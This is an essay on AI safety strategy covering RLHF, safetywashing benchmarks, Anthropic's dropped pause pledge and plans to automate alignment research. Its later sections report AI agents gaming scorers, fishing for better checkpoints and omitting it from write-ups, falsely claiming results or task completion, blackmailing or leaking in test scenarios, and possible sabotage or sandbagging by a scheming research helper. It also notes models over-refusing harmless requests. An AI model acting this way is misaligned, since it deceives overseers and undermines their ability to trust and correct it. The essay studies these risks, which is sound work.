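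Grace also thought that people who worried about AI had a double standard. They had spent years on the enormous technical problem of designing a safe superintelligence, but dismissed the idea of slowing AI down because it would mean persuading a lot of people. She pointed out that people can sometimes coordinate without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because hardly anyone thinks it is a good idea. Similarly, if AI developers all believed that a certain kind of AI would kill them, they wouldn't need a law to stop them from building it.

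However, developers don't all believe this, and those who do tend to think they will be more careful than their rivals. Grace reported the usual reply from the writer Scott Alexander, that a campaign to slow AI down would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies. Most of her examples also lack competition like today's, in which several companies expect to make a fortune within a few years. Still, the second step is partly self-fulfilling, since each company that joins because others are racing gives the next one the same reason to join. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI.

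### Training from human feedback

The best test of whether safety work speeds up dangerous AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually called RLHF. It turns a model that only continues text into an assistant:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
3. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like.
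4. Further training changes the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second.

Training a model on human ratings appeals to safety researchers because nobody has to write down what people want. But the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, so if the raters overlook a mistake, the training rewards it.

The method is also very useful commercially. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success led Google and Microsoft to compete much harder. In January 2023 Christiano, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers can't easily study harder problems until somebody has put the basic solution into practice, and that more ambitious methods, such as debate, use the same ingredients. He also argued that a safety community that avoided everything useful would have little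 practical experience when it needed to build something that worked.

In response to the charge that he had helped speed up AI, Christiano argued that companies could have got nearly the same results by training models to copy good example answers, and that somebody else would have developed RLHF eventually. He also argued that slower progress at first might lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, when people realised what the models could do. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will dislike taxes more. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over four years, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days.

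Critics also worried that RLHF hides faults without removing them. Christiano replied that companies would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder methods, and that researchers could still train models without RLHF. He is probably right about how companies would behave, but a customer or regulator who sees only the finished product may still trust it too much.

### A few days or a few months

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was astonished by the claim that RLHF mattered little to companies' income. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. After it became clear that Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023,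 Christiano accepted an increase of 2% to 5%.

They still disagreed about the effect of the money. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI 1 to 4 weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI research than most AI investment did. He was even more worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because he thought they would be less careful than the existing leaders and would make regulation harder.

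A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot that called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. Habryka took this as evidence for his side. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney on example conversations instead of using RLHF, and Sydney was much less fit to sell than ChatGPT. If the guess was right, Sydney's problems count against Christiano's claim that copying good examples would have worked nearly as well. But Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as its ability to search the web.

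The number of weeks may matter less than either of them suggested. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 16 weeks would then raise the risk by about 0.3 points, and losing one week would raise it by about 0.02. On either estimate, RLHF was worth developing if it lowers the risk by even half a point, but harmful if it only makes products more pleasant to use. The calculation leaves out the effect of new companies joining the race, which could be larger than the effect of the lost time.

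Christiano conceded that he had expected methods like debate to start working on fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the best argument against his early work was that people could have waited until larger models existed. This supports Anthropic's claim that some safety research needs large models, but it doesn't show that safety researchers have to build them. He also thought the main case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all. Several of Anthropic's founders had done so when they led the work on GPT-3.

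Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research because later methods such as Constitutional AI built on it. It also hopes that companies will fund more safety work if that work makes their products more valuable. But when safety work also improves products, it is harder to tell whether a company with a better product has made AI safer or only more capable.

### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. This single score captured about 71% of the differences between the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety tests, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is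 the same, 0% means there is no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Several well-known safety tests did even better than that:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
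| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Is right as often as it expects to be | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety tests closely tracked capability, so a company could train a larger model, report better scores on them and call this progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They criticised Google DeepMind for citing part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. Scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability, and the test's makers had included it only as a comparison for the real bias questions.

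If a fault goes away as models become more capable, companies will fix it in the normal course of business, so donors who pay for research on it have little counterfactual impact. They should prefer problems that remain or get worse, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. But the correlations can't identify all the important problems. They compare different models, so they don't show what a particular safety method does to any one of them. A test that doesn't track capability can still be worthless. And a model that makes fewer mistakes because it is more capable is safer in that respect, even if people could also do more damage by misusing it.

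### Newer evidence from benchmarks

Later studies found much the same split with more models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other tests of the same kind, and more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ accuracy again seemed to measure reasoning more than bias, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a company can improve its refusal score simply by making a model more cautious.

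The results for agents are less consistent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more knowledge were better at completing customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60, but somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 among 40. One of the safety tests was also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 real models.

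Other agent tests give mixed results on how capability affects safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation, with a correlation of about 0.10. More capable models generally did better on *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers long computer tasks, although this comparison excluded runs in which the model failed to carry out the task. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

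Differences between developers are the most useful evidence for judging the companies. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores depending on the developer. In the fictional scenarios, Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. This suggests that a company's choices can make its models behave better than capability alone would, though the study couldn't establish the cause. These results don't show that the company has reduced the risk from other developers' models, or that the good behaviour will last in much more capable models.

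### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic said it would soon commit to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI says that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. That influence is some of the best evidence that a careful company can change how others behave.

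Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which did not emerge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

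Anthropic may be right about what pausing alone would achieve, but it had serious competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable mainly because keeping it might require the company to give something up. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises. The change also weakens Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario. It can still publish evidence that advanced AI is too dangerous to build, but the warning will be less convincing if the company keeps building it.

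The dispute over racing to build AI for the sake of safety had resumed before Anthropic dropped its promise. In December 2025 Dai's *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI* renewed his objections to such a race. One reply argued, much as Anthropic would two months later, that if a project pauses to wait for the world's agreement, somebody else will build the AI in the meantime. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, looked back on the field's strategy in *What just happened?* *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarises his charges that the field did research very similar to capabilities work, and trusted Anthropic too much after making the same mistake with OpenAI. Anthropic's February argument is an answer to these critics only if its presence near the front makes other companies more careful, and the critics are right if it mostly makes them hurry.

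### Evidence that would help decide

Nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI and Anthropic, but some kinds of evidence would make one side's story more likely:

- **Why rivals sped up.** Internal records from Google and Microsoft could show which investments they made because of ChatGPT and which they had already planned. Similar records could show whether Anthropic's releases cause other companies to bring theirs forward.
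- **What rivals copied.** If other companies adopted a safety method soon after Anthropic or OpenAI published it, and had no plans of their own for anything similar, the leaders lowered the risk from more than their own models. A method that also improves the product is weaker evidence, because rivals would have wanted it anyway.
- **Which discoveries needed the newest models.** Researchers could try to reproduce the companies' main safety findings on models a year or two older. If most of the findings hold up, the first step of the argument is weak.
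- **Whether better behaviour lasts.** A company's models should stay safer than equally capable rivals on tests that don't track capability, including tests that outsiders design and the company hasn't seen.
- **What safety has cost.** A company that delayed a profitable model for a year because of its own safety findings, while its competitors carried on, would give strong evidence that it means what it says. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 is a small example, from a time when much less money was at stake.

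## The plan to have AI systems do the safety research

OpenAI and Anthropic now have another reason to want the most capable models, because such models might do the safety research themselves. People would then only have to build an AI that is good at research and that they can trust to work out how to align a superintelligence.

### From Leike's proposal to OpenAI's team

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, set out the idea in 2022. He borrowed the business term "minimum viable product", meaning the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use, and proposed building the simplest AI that would speed up alignment research. His argument went roughly like this:

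1. Aligning a superintelligence may be too hard for people to do alone.
2. Building an AI that does alignment research about as well as the best experts should be easier.
3. Judging research is easier than producing it, so people can pick out the AI's good ideas.
4. The AI can then help align a slightly more capable successor, which helps align the next one, and so on.

Leike asked how good the best of a million ideas from a future model might be. He also thought the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, so an AI system that could do research would let organisations turn more computing power into more progress. His plan relied on a prospect similar to one Karnofsky had used as an objection in 2012, when Karnofsky said that a tool AGI would make earlier Friendliness theory pointless.

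OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It would use AIs to help judge other AIs' work, search its models for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. A solution would count only if it came with evidence that convinced other researchers.

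OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, so it would be only 2% of the total if the company's computing power grew tenfold. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic, which has since published the most detailed experiments on the idea.

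The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the plan its most careful defence in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He argued that people had been wrong to ask whether humans could align a superintelligence. If they could, they could also align a weaker AI to help them, so using an AI helper would be feasible whenever aligning a superintelligence directly was, and perhaps even when it wasn't. He admitted that nearly all the difficulty might lie in building the helper, though he doubted it.

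### The effect on the value of human work

A made-up example shows how the plan affects the value of research done now. Suppose 500 people work on safety for two years, producing 1,000 researcher-years of work. An AI helper then multiplies their output by ten, so they produce another 10,000 researcher-years in the two years left before AI becomes dangerous. If the first 1,000 went into theory that the helper could have produced, it could redo that work in about ten weeks.

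The plan lowers S in the formula for lives saved, because AI systems are now among the others who might have done the work anyway. But the result depends on how long those systems are available. If they arrive only two months before the danger, they add about 830 researcher-years, and the earlier human work makes up more than half of the total.

It also depends on how much of the helper's output people can use. If they can confirm only a fifth of it as sound, the 10,000 researcher-years shrink to 2,000, and redoing the early theory takes a year. If the first 1,000 researcher-years had instead gone into methods for checking AI research, and had raised the usable share from 20% to 40%, they would have added 2,000 researcher-years of sound work. That is twice what the theory would have been worth even if the helper could never have redone it.

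Something similar has already happened in programming. Human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Ten times as much labour may also produce much less than ten times the progress, because researchers have to wait for experiments and computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers' labour about five times faster would only double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a far larger speed-up, roughly ten times what it was seeing. If AI help only doubled the output of safety research, the early work would be a third of the total. Carlsmith points out that safety experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments,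 so waiting for it may slow them less.

A researcher who believes in the plan should therefore shift from theory that an AI system could redo to checking the research such systems produce, but shouldn't dismiss the theory completely. People also need some understanding of their own to check anything.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The best results so far come from problems where results can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a small version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. A weak model teaches a stronger one by showing it answers. The score is 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it can.

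Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Anthropic then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run code, a shared forum, and a server that scored their ideas. The copies reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train real products, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the stronger model choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic had chosen this research problem because it was unusually easy to automate, and said most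 alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. Claude read the literature, proposed a method, tried it, and repeated the process. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the best ones also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favoured Claude because it made more than 150 attempts in one run and saw the scores, while the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals.

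Part of this experiment tested whether an AI can align a more capable one, which Leike's plan depends on. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The methods were also mostly refinements of published ones, and on sycophancy, 98% of Claude's proposals used the same known technique.

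AI systems did much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

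GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method from their training data but still didn't match it, so the models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

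Epoch set a harder standard than Anthropic. It compared the models it tested with a method that people had published because it worked, whereas Anthropic's first human baseline was a week's work by two people. Epoch's test covered only one invention, though, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly. For now, the evidence suggests that AI can do a lot of useful safety research once someone has defined a numerical measure of success, and that people still have to do most of the rest.

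### Recognising flawed research

Leike's third step, that judging research is easier than producing it, is the one critics attack most. He defended it in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying it held for many tasks, including alignment research. Epoch's test is a small counterexample. Both models in the test reran nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its write-up entirely. Epoch's staff found out by checking every result, which takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

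Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They say the end product of automated research is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much they can infer about the real danger from the results. People are bad at this kind of judgement and rarely find out when they get it wrong.

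Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find than a person's:

- Training rewards the AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the kind reviewers miss.
- An AI makes mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, which tells the model under test what the test is for.
- Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.
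- The AI may produce more research than people have time to read, or rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

Shared mistakes matter a great deal when people combine evidence. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new model is safe. Its AI researchers then write ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the model is unsafe falls below 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption, together they may count for no more than one paper, which would leave the risk at one in three. A company that treated them as independent could then badly underestimate the risk, even if each paper's own result were correct.

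Leike answered part of this by arguing that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they couldn't adopt a good one from a human researcher either. Carlsmith thinks the two cases differ because people usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work, which makes up for some of the flaws in their checking. He also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism community spent ten years unable to decide whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about alignment, even though both were honest and human.

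Carlsmith himself replies that some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number improved. In ordinary science they must also interpret experiments, but people have done this successfully for centuries. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, and often go on disagreeing. Much alignment research is ordinary science, so he would automate that first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work.

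For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can get the right results from the AI. If debate between AIs helps the physicists do this, it might also help with questions about alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues also want experiments of this kind but are less confident about what the results would prove. A method that works on string theory may not work on alignment, and nobody can check directly whether it does. They also say that existing methods for breaking a hard question into easier ones don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. This seems right, and it makes how to combine evidence a good problem for people to work on now.

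Carlsmith is somewhat reassured because companies also need to check AI work in biology, programming and business, and will spend heavily on learning how. But a donor who funds general checking methods may only replace money that companies would have spent. Donations probably do more for the conceptual questions specific to alignment, where there is little to sell.

### Trusting the helper

The plan can fail in a worse way if the AI doing the research is misaligned. An AI that secretly sought power could put subtle errors into its research, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best. Its developers would then have to align it before they could trust its alignment research.

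The plan isn't quite circular, because the helper can be much weaker than a superintelligence. Leike thought the helper didn't need to be fully aligned, since it would be useful even if it shared only some of what it knew. Carlsmith added that an AI can contribute to a long project by doing short tasks, without having long-term goals of its own. He also thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and expected the first AIs capable of expert research to be similar if they arrived soon. If those AIs were scheming, he would first look for a different plan.

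The cheating in Anthropic's experiments is a warning, although gaming a score is much less serious than plotting against developers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work in the later experiment, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the attempts, because this model's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning. But a Claude model that checks other Claude models may share their blind spots. Models also seem to behave worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task 29% of the time.

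Small chances of error also add up over a series of helpers. If ten generations of AI each help approve the next, and each approval has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. People might catch an early mistake later, but a misaligned helper would have a reason to hide it. MIRI argues for a halt partly because it believes people can't align even the first helper well enough.

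Automated safety research that fails could still be useful if people notice the failure. Carlsmith argues that the research might produce convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, even if it never finds a way to make the model safe, and that this evidence could persuade people to stop.

### The effect on capabilities

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable, because most of the daily work is the same in both fields. In 2022, Leike named this as one of the main drawbacks of his proposal, but he thought companies would automate AI research anyway, in which case the plan wouldn't change the overall rate of progress.

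Even so, AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure whether a change improved performance, and if they make a mistake, they can try again. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years of ordinary research away, and making it safe would take eight. Without AI's help, the safety work would be finished two years before dangerous AI arrived. If AI makes capabilities research five times as fast and safety research three times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after two years and the safety work is finished eight months later.

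AI is already speeding up the companies' research. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude works under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The estimate measures who directs the work, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes.

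METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence about speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

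Nobody has published a comparable figure for safety research, so it is impossible to say which of the two fields AI is helping more.

Carlsmith doubts that safety-minded projects should worry much about their own effect on capabilities. He argues that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that a little extra hardly matters, and that the benefit to safety can easily outweigh it. This defence is reasonable for a small charity that uses existing models, but much weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, because their spending is a large part of the total.

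He accepts that companies could use the plan as cover for dangerous work, and that people might relax because they expect the AIs to solve the problem, but he argues that neither danger makes the plan wrong. Still, a company that expects a future model to solve alignment has less reason to hold that model back until somebody else has solved it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It had earlier promised to solve the alignment of superintelligence by July 2027.

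Carlsmith thinks that slowing down remains extremely important even if automation works. In the example with 500 researchers, a three-month delay adds 125 researcher-years of work if it happens before the helper arrives and 1,250 if it happens afterward, which is more than people did in all the time before the helper. Anthropic has called for a verifiable international way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, as The Next Web reported, though the company no longer promises to pause alone.

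Using such a mechanism well would require knowing how far automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI research abilities are becoming harder to measure.
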